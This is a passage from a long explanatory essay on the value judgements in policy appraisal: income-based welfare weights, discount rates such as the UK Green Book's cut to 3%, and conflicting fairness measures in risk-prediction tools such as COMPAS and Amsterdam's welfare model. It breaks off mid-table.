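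Few people know their own ε, but a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun can help. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), Okun imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much leakage people would accept. If ε is 1.3, £1 for a household on £10,000 counts the same as £6.06 for one on £40,000. A councillor with that ε should therefore accept a transfer from the richer household to the poorer one even if 83% of the money is lost on the way. Someone who finds that loss excessive should choose a lower ε.

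### Whether 1.3 is a fact

HM Treasury treats the exponent as an estimate of how fast extra income loses its value, and some of the evidence comes from happiness surveys. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated it at 1.26 in "The Marginal Utility of Income" (2008), using surveys from more than 50 countries. But to get such an estimate, researchers have to assume something about how people use the happiness scale, for instance that a rise from 3 to 4 is the same improvement as a rise from 7 to 8.

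Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that there is no objective way to compare different people's wellbeing, and that every method of estimating the value of extra income relies on strong assumptions, which people do not always recognise. Hammitt concludes that governments must choose the weights by judgement. Robbins held a similar view but took it as a reason for economists to keep such comparisons out of their science. A government, however, has to use some set of weights, even if they are all 1.

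Hammitt adds that, at the same income, weights are likely to be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left to live. The Treasury's formula ignores age. Many people would object to a formula that gave a pound less weight when it went to a pensioner, even with proof that pensioners benefit less from it. Their objection would be moral, which suggests that the weights are not purely an estimate of how much people benefit.

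Even a perfect estimate of how much good a pound does would not settle the weights. Suppose an extra pound does four times as much good for a household on £10,000 as for one on £40,000. A follower of Bentham would give the poorer household's pound four times the weight. Someone who holds the priority view might add that each unit of wellbeing matters one and a half times as much when it goes to the poorer household, and would give the pound six times the weight. An ε of 1.3 gives almost exactly that ratio. An ε of 1.3 can therefore be either a Benthamite's estimate of how much good money does for people or a combination of a lower estimate and a moral view.

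Freeman and Groom conflate weighting people's money with weighting their wellbeing when they describe the effect of their recommended value of 1.25. They write that this value puts 2.4 times more weight on the wellbeing of a person who has half the income of another. In the Treasury's account, the extra weight applies to the poorer person's pounds, because each pound does more good, while everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

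### Counting every pound equally

An analyst who leaves out the weights has set ε to 0. Richer people can pay more for the same safer road, so an unweighted total of willingness to pay counts people partly by how much money they have.

The usual defence of unweighted totals goes back to 1939, when the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a test of good policy that did not require comparing different people's satisfaction. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a policy is an improvement if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, which hurt landowners but made bread cheaper. Kaldor argued that economists could show that compensation was possible, but that whether to pay it was a political question.

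A passes this test against B. If the council chose A, the households on £40,000 could give £2 million to the poor households, leaving them as well off as under B, and still keep £1 million. But the test doesn't require them to pay anything, and the poor households can't heat their homes with money they never receive. Amartya Sen objects that the test is redundant if the winners do pay, since everyone then gains, and unconvincing if they don't.

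Hicks also argued that, over many policies, the gains and losses would even out and almost everyone would end up better off. This prediction may hold where each policy helps a different group more or less at random. But willingness to pay depends on income, so unweighted totals repeatedly favour the better-off. A city that decided ten policies by total gain could end up helping the same well-off suburb each time.

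A stronger argument is that governments should choose policies by total gain and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Suppose the council picks A and the government taxes A's households £2.4 million for the benefit of the poor ones. If 10% is lost through administration and people working less, the poor households receive £2.16 million, which leaves them better off than under B, and A's households still gain £600,000. This works as long as less than a third of the money is lost. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a similar argument about legal rules in 1994. They pointed out that a rule that favours the poor serves its main purpose less well and also discourages people from earning more, just as a tax does, because they lose the advantage as their income rises.

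This argument limits how much extra weight anyone should give to gains for poorer people. If the tax system can deliver £1 to a poor household at a cost of £1.50 to richer ones, it makes no sense to choose a programme that costs them £6 to deliver the same £1, even for someone who thinks £6 would be worth it.

But the argument works only if the transfer happens. British councils can't tax incomes, and a council that chooses A can't make Parliament compensate the poor households. Even a national government, which can set taxes, may find that voters accept cheap heating for the poor but not higher taxes to pay for cash benefits. Some losses are also hard to compensate with money. A family living beside a new incinerator may prefer clean air to a cheque, and the tax office doesn't know which families do. The case for leaving the weights out is strongest when the government choosing the policy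 can also adjust taxes and is likely to do so, which is partly a question of fact.

### Weights in British and American guidance

British officials calculate weights using the median household income as the reference. HM Treasury has them first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, since a single person lives better on £30,000 than a family of four does. One common scale assumes that two adults with two young children need 2.1 times as much as a single adult, so the family would need £63,000 to live as well. That ratio is open to argument too, and a scale that assumed children needed more would raise the weights for families.

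The manual does not require weights for every proposal. If a policy has only small effects on who gets what, officials may just describe them. If redistribution is an objective or the effects are highly significant, officials should estimate how the gains and losses affect each group's welfare. The economists Freeman and Groom say that officials use weights inconsistently, and they want weighting to become a normal part of appraisal.

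Freeman and Groom also ask the Treasury to consider carefully whether to use the median or the mean as the reference income. Suppose the median income is £30,000 and the mean is £36,000. Switching to the mean multiplies every weight by 1.2^1.3, or about 1.27. This doesn't change how projects rank if officials weight costs and benefits alike. But if they weight the benefits and leave the cost to taxpayers unweighted, every project's benefits look 27% larger, and some projects that would have failed will pass.

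The proposed cut in the exponent from 1.3 to 1.25 would matter less. A pound for a household on half the median income would count 2.38 times as much as one for the typical household, instead of 2.46 times. B would still beat A by £7.90 million to £2.09 million. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York. It is unclear whether they accepted the new exponent, since HM Treasury describes the October 2026 update as a change to discounting and does not mention welfare weights.

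Weights also affect how regions compare. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reports concerns that earlier guidance favoured London and the South East, but London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* notes that the Treasury's own review found no conclusive evidence that the method was biased against any region. Both could be right, because "bias" may mean different things in each case. Suppose a new railway line would raise incomes by 2% in either of two towns of equal size. People on £40,000 would gain £800 each and people on £25,000 would gain £500, so the richer town ranks higher if officials add up pounds. If they weight the gains using an ε of 1, the towns tie. Adding up pounds will therefore look biased to someone who thinks equal percentage gains should count equally, but not to someone who thinks every pound should.

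The United States briefly adopted a similar approach. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, revised Circular A-4, its guide to how federal agencies should analyse their rules. The new version allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income and recommended an exponent of 1.4. Suppose a rule would cost households on twice the median income $100 million and bring $60 million to households on half the median. Without weights, the rule has a net cost of $40 million. With an exponent of 1.4, the weighted cost is $38 million and the weighted benefit is $158 million, so the rule has a net benefit of $120 million.

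On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new circular and restore the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies describe separately who gains and who loses, but it contains no standard weights. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argues that weights are a feasible way for many federal agencies to overcome a bias against people on low incomes.

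Analysts who use weights have to avoid making the same adjustment twice. American agencies already value everyone's safety at one average figure, such as the EPA's $12 million, instead of at what each person would pay. If they then applied the 2023 weights, preventing a death among people on half the median income would be worth about $32 million, and preventing one among people on twice the median about $4.5 million. Hardly anyone who supports weights wants that, because the weights are meant to correct for differences in what people can afford, and using an average figure already does so.

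### Rich and poor regions in climate models

The argument for leaving redistribution to taxes is especially weak in climate policy, because there is no world government to tax rich countries and compensate poor ones. Yet several leading models of the climate and the economy use Negishi weights, which count the wellbeing of people in rich regions more heavily. Suppose an extra dollar does four times as much good for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $40,000. Negishi weights then count the richer person's wellbeing four times as much, so a dollar counts the same for both, as it would if ε were set to 0 when comparing regions.

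Lang (2026) explains in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that the modellers had practical reasons for this. Negishi proved in 1960 that weights of this kind lead to the outcome a competitive market would reach, which makes that outcome easier to compute. Without them, a model that maximises total wellbeing would recommend enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who built the RICE model, regarded such transfers as politically unrealistic. The weights also produce a single carbon price for the whole world, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

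Critics such as Elizabeth Stanton reply that the models are inconsistent. The models assume that a dollar matters less to people in the future because those people will be richer, but they don't assume that it matters less to richer people today.

Lang reran RICE counting everyone's wellbeing equally, while still ruling out transfers between regions. With a single worldwide carbon price, the best price for 2025 was about 15% higher than under Negishi weights, mainly because Africa suffers the most from each extra tonne emitted and has the fastest-growing population. The single price that would suit Africa best is more than twice the one that would suit the United States. When the price could differ between regions, it was higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions over time were 21% lower. Lang compares the Negishi method to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal weights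 to something close to one person, one vote.

Weighting people equally does not always favour stricter climate policy. Suppose a further cut in emissions would cost a rich region $60 million and a poor one $20 million, and would prevent $40 million of damage in the rich region and $30 million in the poor one. In plain dollars, the cut costs $80 million and saves only $70 million. If dollars count four times as much in the poor region, the cost is $140 million and the saving $160 million, so the cut is worth making. But if each region bore $40 million of the cost, the weighted cost would be $200 million and the cut would not be worth making. Lang proves that whether equal weights favour stricter or looser policy depends on how damage and the burden of cutting emissions are spread across countries, so only evidence about both can show which policy the weights favour.

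Users of Negishi weights can fairly say that they are simulating markets, not recommending anything, as long as they only want to predict what markets would do. But a government that adopts the resulting carbon price because it is optimal in the model needs a reason to count people's wellbeing in proportion to their wealth, and Negishi's theorem doesn't provide one.

### Extra weight for severe illness

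Health services can give priority to the worse off without considering income. In 2022 NICE introduced extra weights for treatments for severe illness, replacing an earlier rule that had favoured treatments for people near the end of life. It measures severity by comparing the QALYs patients can expect under existing treatment with the QALYs people of the same age and sex can normally expect. Each QALY gained is multiplied by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of the QALYs they would otherwise have had. The multiplier rises to 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

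If a disease leaves 50-year-olds with 5 QALYs instead of 25, they lose 20, so the higher weight applies. A new medicine that gives each of them one more QALY for £50,000 would normally be too expensive, but NICE counts the gain as 1.7 QALYs, so the cost per weighted QALY falls to about £29,400, which is inside its current range. The percentage thresholds mainly help older patients. An 85-year-old who could have expected 4 QALYs can't lose 12, but if an illness leaves them with 0.4, they have lost 90% and qualify for the weight of 1.2.

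NICE's severity weights are a clearer case of the priority view than the Green Book's weights. The Treasury can say that a pound does more good for a poor person, but a QALY is the same amount of health whoever gets it, so no such estimate can justify counting it 1.7 times. The reason has to be that helping people who are very ill matters more. NICE chose the sizes of the weights partly so that the new rule would cost the health service about as much as the old one. That is a sensible way to control a budget, but it doesn't show that 1.7 is the right amount of priority.

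Giving priority to the severely ill also means less health for other patients. At the York estimate of £13,000 per QALY, the £50,000 would have bought about 3.8 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. Someone who wants the largest total health gain would refuse the medicine, while someone who gives enough extra weight to the severely ill would buy it. But nobody knows exactly which patients lose the 3.8 QALYs, and some of them may be severely ill too. If researchers found that most of them were severely ill, even a supporter of priority for the worst off would have reason to refuse the medicine.

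## Deciding how much the future counts

Many policies cost money now and bring benefits decades later, often to people who are still children or not yet born. To compare the two, analysts use discounting, which reduces a future cost or benefit a little for every year until it arrives. If the discount rate is *r* and a benefit arrives in *t* years,

present value = benefit / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3%, £103 next year is worth £100 today, and so is £106.09 in two years. Analysts adjust for inflation first, so the discount does not reflect rising prices.

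The rate makes little difference over a year or two and a great deal over decades. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent £100 million of damage in 30 years' time:

| Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 3.5%, Britain's standard rate from 2003 to 2026 | £35.6 million |
| 3%, the new rate | £41.2 million |
| 2.5%, the new rate without pure time preference | £47.7 million |

The engineers' forecast is the same in every row, but a £40 million barrier fails at the old rate and passes at the new one. A £45 million barrier fails at both but passes at 2.5%.

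### The Ramsey rule

Economists who derive the rate from a view of social welfare usually start with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + μg

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Mu (μ) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, as inequality aversion does in welfare weights. Delta (δ) is pure time preference, the reduction in a benefit's value only because it comes later.

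The product μg is a welfare weight for people who live at different times. Suppose the average person consumes £20,000 a year and growth is 2%. In 30 years the average will be about £36,200. An extra pound at that point will count 0.55 times as much as a pound today if μ is 1, and 0.30 times if μ is 2. A δ of 0.5% reduces the weight by another 14% over the 30 years. If μ is 1, the combined weight is about 0.48, the same as discounting at 2.5%.

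The growth rate is a forecast that events can prove wrong, while pure time preference is a value judgement. Mu can be part estimate and part value judgement, like the exponent in the Green Book's welfare weights.

Someone who cares more about inequality will choose a higher μ, which makes the future count for *less*, because future people will probably be richer. If they will be poorer, a higher μ makes the future count for more. With growth of −1% a year, a μ of 1.25 and a δ of 0.5%, the discount rate is −0.75%, and it is worth spending up to £125 million today to prevent the £100 million of flood damage. Two people with identical values should therefore use different rates if they disagree about growth.

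### Whether later wellbeing matters less

Ramsey thought δ, the rate at which welfare is discounted just for coming later, should be zero, and he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". If δ is 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as 1.6 deaths a century from now or 12 deaths 500 years from now, even if everyone concerned is equally well off.

A common defence of δ appeals to human nature. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists from November 2026, Matthew Taylor points out that people look forward to the weekend and put off going to the dentist. That is true, but basing a rate for public policy on it requires the further premise that governments should treat other people's futures as people treat their own. Taylor also says that people delay going to the dentist even when they know that waiting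 might make things worse, which is a reason to distrust their impatience.

Parfit considered a better defence of discounting, that people may care more about their own children and fellow citizens than about strangers in the distant future. He accepted that this might justify some partiality. But concern for one's family doesn't shrink by a fixed percentage every year, and he denied that such partiality could excuse seriously harming those strangers.

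The more worrying objection to a δ of zero is that it may require people alive now to give up too much. If the wellbeing of future people counts fully, a tiny improvement that lasts for ever can outweigh an enormous sacrifice today, because there are so many of them. This objection played a large part in the best-known dispute about discounting.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. It concluded that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of the world's income every year for ever, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Nordhaus, one of the builders of the RICE model, replied that this result depended on Stern's discount rate. Their numbers were roughly these:

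| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| μ | 1 | 2 |
| *g* | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value of $100 million of damage in 100 years | $24.9 million | $0.5 million |

Stern gave later wellbeing the same weight as present wellbeing. He discounted it by 0.1% a year only to allow for the chance, about 10% per century, that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits, so the discount is a forecast. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into his own model, the best near-term carbon tax rose about tenfold.

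Little of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates came from disagreement about facts. If Stern had accepted Nordhaus's growth forecast, his rate would have been 2.1%, still far below Nordhaus's 5.5%.

Nordhaus pressed the objection about sacrifice with an invented case. Scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.1% of the world's consumption every year from 2200 onward, forever. Nordhaus calculated that, on Stern's values, people today should give up as much as 56% of a year's consumption to remove it. Most people find that absurd. Partha Dasgupta similarly objected that Stern's values would require people to save 97.5% of their income in a simple economy where investments return 4% a year and technology never improves. Stern answered that people should save much less in a model with technical progress.

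Neither example shows that δ should be high. Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but objected to the μ of 1, which too easily lets small gains to rich descendants justify large losses now. Nordhaus found that a δ of 0.1% and a μ of about 3 gave nearly the same climate policy as his own numbers. So a person can count every generation equally and still reject Stern's discount rate, provided growth continues. But if warming might leave future people poorer than people today, a high μ supports stricter policy. Whether warming might do this is partly a scientific question.

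### Reading the rate off markets

Nordhaus chose his δ and μ so that the formula matched the returns that investors actually earn. He criticized Stern for taking the approach of a world planner, "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Britain had itself used a market approach until 2003, with HM Treasury basing the rate on what money would have earned if left in the private sector.

There is a good argument for doing this that does not rely on pure time preference. Suppose the government could put the barrier's £45 million into investments that return 3% a year. In 30 years it would have £109 million, enough to pay for the £100 million of flood damage with £9 million left over. Even a government that cared only about the people of that time would invest the money rather than build the barrier.

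But somebody has to set up the fund, and every government for 30 years has to leave it alone. The Kaldor-Hicks test has the same weakness, since it relies on compensation that may never be paid. If the real alternative to the barrier is a tax cut, people alive now will spend much of the money, and the flood victims will get neither the barrier nor the fund. The argument also assumes money can make up for the damage, which is doubtful if the flood kills people.

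Another argument for using interest rates is that they reflect how much people care about the future when they save and borrow, and perhaps a democratic government should follow the public's preferences rather than a philosopher's. Yet people mostly save for their own old age and their own families, and people who will be born in 2060 can't buy bonds today. Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to concern for later generations. For about a decade before 2022, Britain's inflation-linked government bonds mostly paid less than inflation, partly because the Bank of England was buying huge amounts of government debt. A government that copied those yields would have counted £1 in 2050 as worth more than £1 today, and would then have reversed that judgement within a year or so.

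There is also no single market rate to copy. According to Freeman and Groom, in June 2026 inflation-linked government bonds with 20 years to run yielded 2.2% above inflation, while investors in British shares could expect to earn about five percentage points more than on safe assets. Anyone who uses a market rate has to decide which of these investments a public project resembles, and has already decided that the preferences of today's savers should determine how much the future counts.

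One drawback of the ethical approach is that people disagree about δ and μ, and small disagreements have large effects. Most respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey of interested parties still preferred it, as did the research centre CETEx in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. They have the better case when the benefits go to people who can't yet save or vote. But when a government can actually invest the money for the people the policy would benefit, it would be foolish to ignore the market return.

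### What the experts recommend

"Discounting Disentangled" (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting, nearly all economists, about the rate governments should use for safe long-term projects. Their answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. They agreed much less about the values used to calculate it. For δ, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted simply because it comes later, their figures ranged from 0% to 8%, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, and zero was the most common answer. For μ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, they ranged from 0 to 5. Most of the experts recommended a different rate from the one the simple Ramsey rule gives with their own numbers.

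Nesje and colleagues later put similar questions to a smaller group of philosophers. The title of their 2023 paper gives the result: "Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons".

This agreement is useful, as it was when both camps on the council voted for programme C. A government that uses 2% has chosen a number that few experts will find outrageous. But the median answer on δ is only the middle of a range of moral opinions, and Weber warned that a compromise is no truer than the positions on either side. Experts on discounting know far more than other people about what follows from a δ of 0.5%, but they may not know better how much future people matter.

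### The review of Britain's rate

When the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to review the British rate, they combined the two approaches. They updated the Ramsey rule, compared the result with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance, and then added something for risk. The table gives the old and new numbers, and shows the effect of each change on the rate in percentage points, taking the changes in the order listed:

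| Component | Old | New | Effect on the rate | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | Value |
| Growth (*g*) | 2% | 1.5% | −0.5 | Forecast |
| Mu (μ) | 1 | 1.25 | +0.375 | Mixed |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% | −0.5 | Mixed, mainly forecast |
| Rounding from 1.875% to 2% | none | 0.125% | +0.125 | Choice of method |
| Catastrophe, now project risk | 1% | 1% | 0 | Mixed |
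| Total | 3.5% | 3% | −0.5 | |

The growth figure is the easiest to classify. The old figure of 2% was the average growth rate from 1949 to 1999. Official forecasts and data from the past 50 years now both suggest about 1.5%.

The change to μ raised the discount rate. The Treasury had been using a lower μ to compare people living at different times than it used in its welfare weights, and Freeman and Groom wanted the same value for both, partly for simplicity. Consistency is attractive because, if officials believe that a pound does less good for the rich, it should also do less good for the rich of 2056. But someone whose μ includes a moral view about inequality could reasonably object more to a gap between neighbours than to one between generations, and so want two values.

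The disaster term allows for a small chance that the future will be much poorer than expected, for example after a very deep recession. Suppose consumption next year has a 99% chance of staying the same and a 1% chance of halving. With a μ of 1.25, a pound would count 2.38 times as much if consumption halved, so a guaranteed pound next year counts about 1.4% more than a pound today. With a μ of 3, it would count 7% more. Economists can estimate the chance of disaster from history, but how much the disaster matters depends partly on values.

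These changes produce 1.875%. Freeman and Groom recommended 2% because the other sources supported that figure. Rounding up reduces the barrier's benefit by £1.5 million. Bond yields are a reasonable check on the growth forecast, because they tend to fall when savers expect slow growth. They can't check δ in the same way, since they don't measure what anyone owes to later generations.

The final 1% used to cover the chance of catastrophe, of people dying before they could benefit and of projects becoming obsolete, with no breakdown between them. It is still 1%, but it now covers the kind of risk most public projects carry. A new railway, for instance, is busiest when the economy is booming, which is when an extra pound matters least. Freeman and Groom's welfare-based calculation supported 0.5%, market data suggested 1.9%, and their survey suggested about 1%, which they chose. Had they used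 0.5%, the headline rate would have been 2.5%, the same as if they had kept the 1% and set δ to zero.

Some projects, such as preparing for a pandemic, are most useful when much else is going wrong. For these, the review recommended a discount rate of 1.5%, which makes an expected benefit of £100 million in 30 years worth £64 million today instead of £41.2 million.

The government announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the autumn Budget. Ministers also agreed to review the rate every five years, though judging by the University of York's figures, they accepted no part of three recommendations.

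According to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), the Treasury said the change would give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing". The rate fell mainly because the reviewers expect Britain to grow more slowly and took more account of disasters, not because of the moral correction that phrase suggests. δ did not change, and the higher μ pushed the rate up.

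### Health and the distant future

Britain used to discount health at a separate rate of 1.5%. Officials left μg out of that rate, reasoning that a year of good health does not become less valuable as people get richer. Hayden Holmes, also of the York Health Economics Consortium, adds that people cannot save health as they can money.

Freeman and Groom proposed instead that officials convert health into pounds, let its value rise each year, and discount it at the standard rate. If its value rises by 2% a year, the old standard rate of 3.5% gives almost the same answer as before. At a standard rate of 3%, the method is like discounting health at about 1%. The result therefore depends as much on the forecast of how much people will pay for health as on the discount rate. Every department would also use the same method, which would make it harder to argue for a special rate whenever a project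 does badly at the standard one.

For benefits more than 30 years away, the rate falls further, mainly because growth is uncertain. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, £100 in ten years' time is worth either £90.53 or £61.39 today. The average, £75.96, corresponds to a rate of 2.8%. Over 100 years the two values are £36.97 and £0.76, and their average, £18.87, corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. By then the benefit is almost worthless at the high rate, so the average depends almost entirely on the low one.

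Britain's old discount rates were 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data going back to 1830 and recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods. A benefit of £100 million in 100 years is worth £5.1 million today at the old rates and £7.8 million at the recommended ones. They thought that beyond 125 years the results depend so heavily on small changes in assumptions that officials should stop using a standard rate and analyse the effects on welfare directly.

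### One official rate

The old guidance told officials to run a sensitivity test on very long-term projects, using a δ of zero as well as 0.5%. Freeman and Groom want to abolish all such tests of the discount rate. They think the rate should account only for timing and risk, with one rate for each combination of the two. For projects that affect later generations, officials would show the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

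A department that can choose among several discount rates will be tempted to emphasise the one that favours its project. With a single rate, the judgement about how much the future counts is made once, where Parliament and the public can debate it, instead of in hundreds of separate appraisals. A list of who pays and who gains in each decade also shows more about fairness than two present values do.

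Even with the list, the present value still contains a judgement about fairness. A δ of 0.5% counts the wellbeing of people a century from now 39% less. A minister who wants to treat generations equally would need to know that before deciding how much to correct for it. Freeman and Groom's table gives "0 or 0.5%" as the plausible values of δ, so they accept that a reasonable person could choose either. That choice decides whether the £45 million barrier passes. A minister shown only a present value of £41.2 million and a chart with £45 million spent now and £100 million saved in 30 years could not work this out by eye.

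The Treasury could keep its single rate and still make the judgement visible by asking officials to report each project's break-even rate, at which its benefits equal its costs. The barrier's break-even rate is 2.7%. No department could improve its case by picking a favourable rate, and a minister could see that the barrier fails at 3% but would pass if later wellbeing counted equally.

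## Choosing between standards of fairness that cannot all be met

Governments also make decisions about one person at a time. A judge decides whether to keep a defendant in jail until the trial, and a benefits office decides whose claim to investigate. Both have to predict something they can't observe, and some of their predictions will be wrong. Welfare weights can express a view about who should gain from a policy, but people also disagree about who should suffer from these mistakes. Several standards for deciding this are reasonable, but researchers have proved that a government usually can't meet all of them at once.

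### Three measures of error

Suppose a city uses a computer model to choose which benefit claims to investigate. An innocent claimant whom the model flags is a false positive (FP), and a cheat whom it misses is a false negative (FN). A cheat whom it flags is a true positive (TP), and an innocent claimant whom it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Statisticians combine these counts in several ways:

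| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | What share of flagged people have cheated? | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False positive rate (FPR) | What share of innocent people does the model flag? | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | What share of cheats does the model miss? | FN / (FN + TP) |

Someone could reasonably want predictive values, false positive rates or false negative rates to be equal across groups. Equal predictive values matter to anyone who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. If flagged people from one district are twice as likely to have cheated as flagged people from another, investigators have a reason to treat the two groups differently. Innocent claimants are likely to care more about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being investigated. When the people selected receive a benefit, such as extra tutoring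 or a donated organ, the false negative rate may matter most, because it is the chance that officials pass over someone who needs help.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the measures depend on the base rate *p*, which here is the share of a group that has cheated. In a group of N people, Np have cheated, and the model catches Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For every cheat it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV innocent people. With a PPV of 60%, for instance, it flags two innocent people for every three cheats. Dividing the number of innocent people it flags by the N(1 − p) innocent people in the group gives

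FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose the city receives 1,000 claims from each of two districts. Half of the claimants in Eastside have cheated and 20% of those in Westside:

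| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 500 | 200 |
| Cheats flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Innocent people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

An innocent person in Eastside is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in Westside. This can happen without any prejudice on the city's part, because the model catches more cheats in Eastside and makes proportionally more mistakes there, and those mistakes fall on fewer innocent people.

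The city can equalise the false positive rates if it gives up equality on another measure. If it wants a false positive rate of 10% in both districts, and wants 60% of the people it flags in each to have cheated, it can flag only 125 people in Eastside, of whom 75 have cheated. It will then miss 85% of the cheats in Eastside but 40% of those in Westside. Or it could use a different model that wrongly flags 20% of honest people and misses 40% of cheats in both districts. Then 75% of the people it flags in Eastside will have cheated, compared with 43% in Westside.

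The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, although equal base rates don't guarantee that a model will do equally well for both groups. It also disappears if the model never flags an innocent person, since the false positive rate is then zero for both groups, but no real model meets this condition.

Many tools produce a score instead of a flag, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. It considered three requirements. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to have cheated. Cheats must have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and innocent people must have the same average score, *y*. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*, so px + (1 − p)y = p. In Eastside this means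 that y = 1 − x, and in Westside that 4y = 1 − x. Both can be true only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which is perfect prediction. The result applies to a caseworker's hunches as much as to an algorithm, because it doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

### The argument over COMPAS

The conflict became widely known in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS relies on a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. They counted any score above "low" as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend:

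| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the label meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Both sets of figures were in ProPublica's own tables, so both sides could be right about the data. Because the groups had different base rates, a tool with equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders, instead of 28%, to match the white false positive rate while keeping the predictive values equal.

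The gap in false positive rates matters most when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. If a court added a year to the sentence of everyone who scored above "low", Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an extra 5.4 months on average, compared with 2.8 months for their white counterparts.

Some of the dispute was factual. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too many reoffenders and the true reoffending rate was 36.2%, not 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica had complained about. A more basic problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" probably did reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure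 of Fairness*, add that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. Part of the gap in base rates may therefore reflect policing. Better crime data could show how much, but a court would still have to decide which measure should be equal.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam officials knew about these problems in 2019, when they began designing a model to check welfare applications. Dutch governments had a poor record with such tools. A national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes how the city tried to do better. The article came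 from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which also tested the model.

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of those it did investigate. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The new model, Smart Check, was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

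As its standard of fairness, the city chose what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the share of flags that are wrong (which is 1 − PPV) because they thought it was too concerned with the model's efficiency. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model show how much depended on the choice:

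| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
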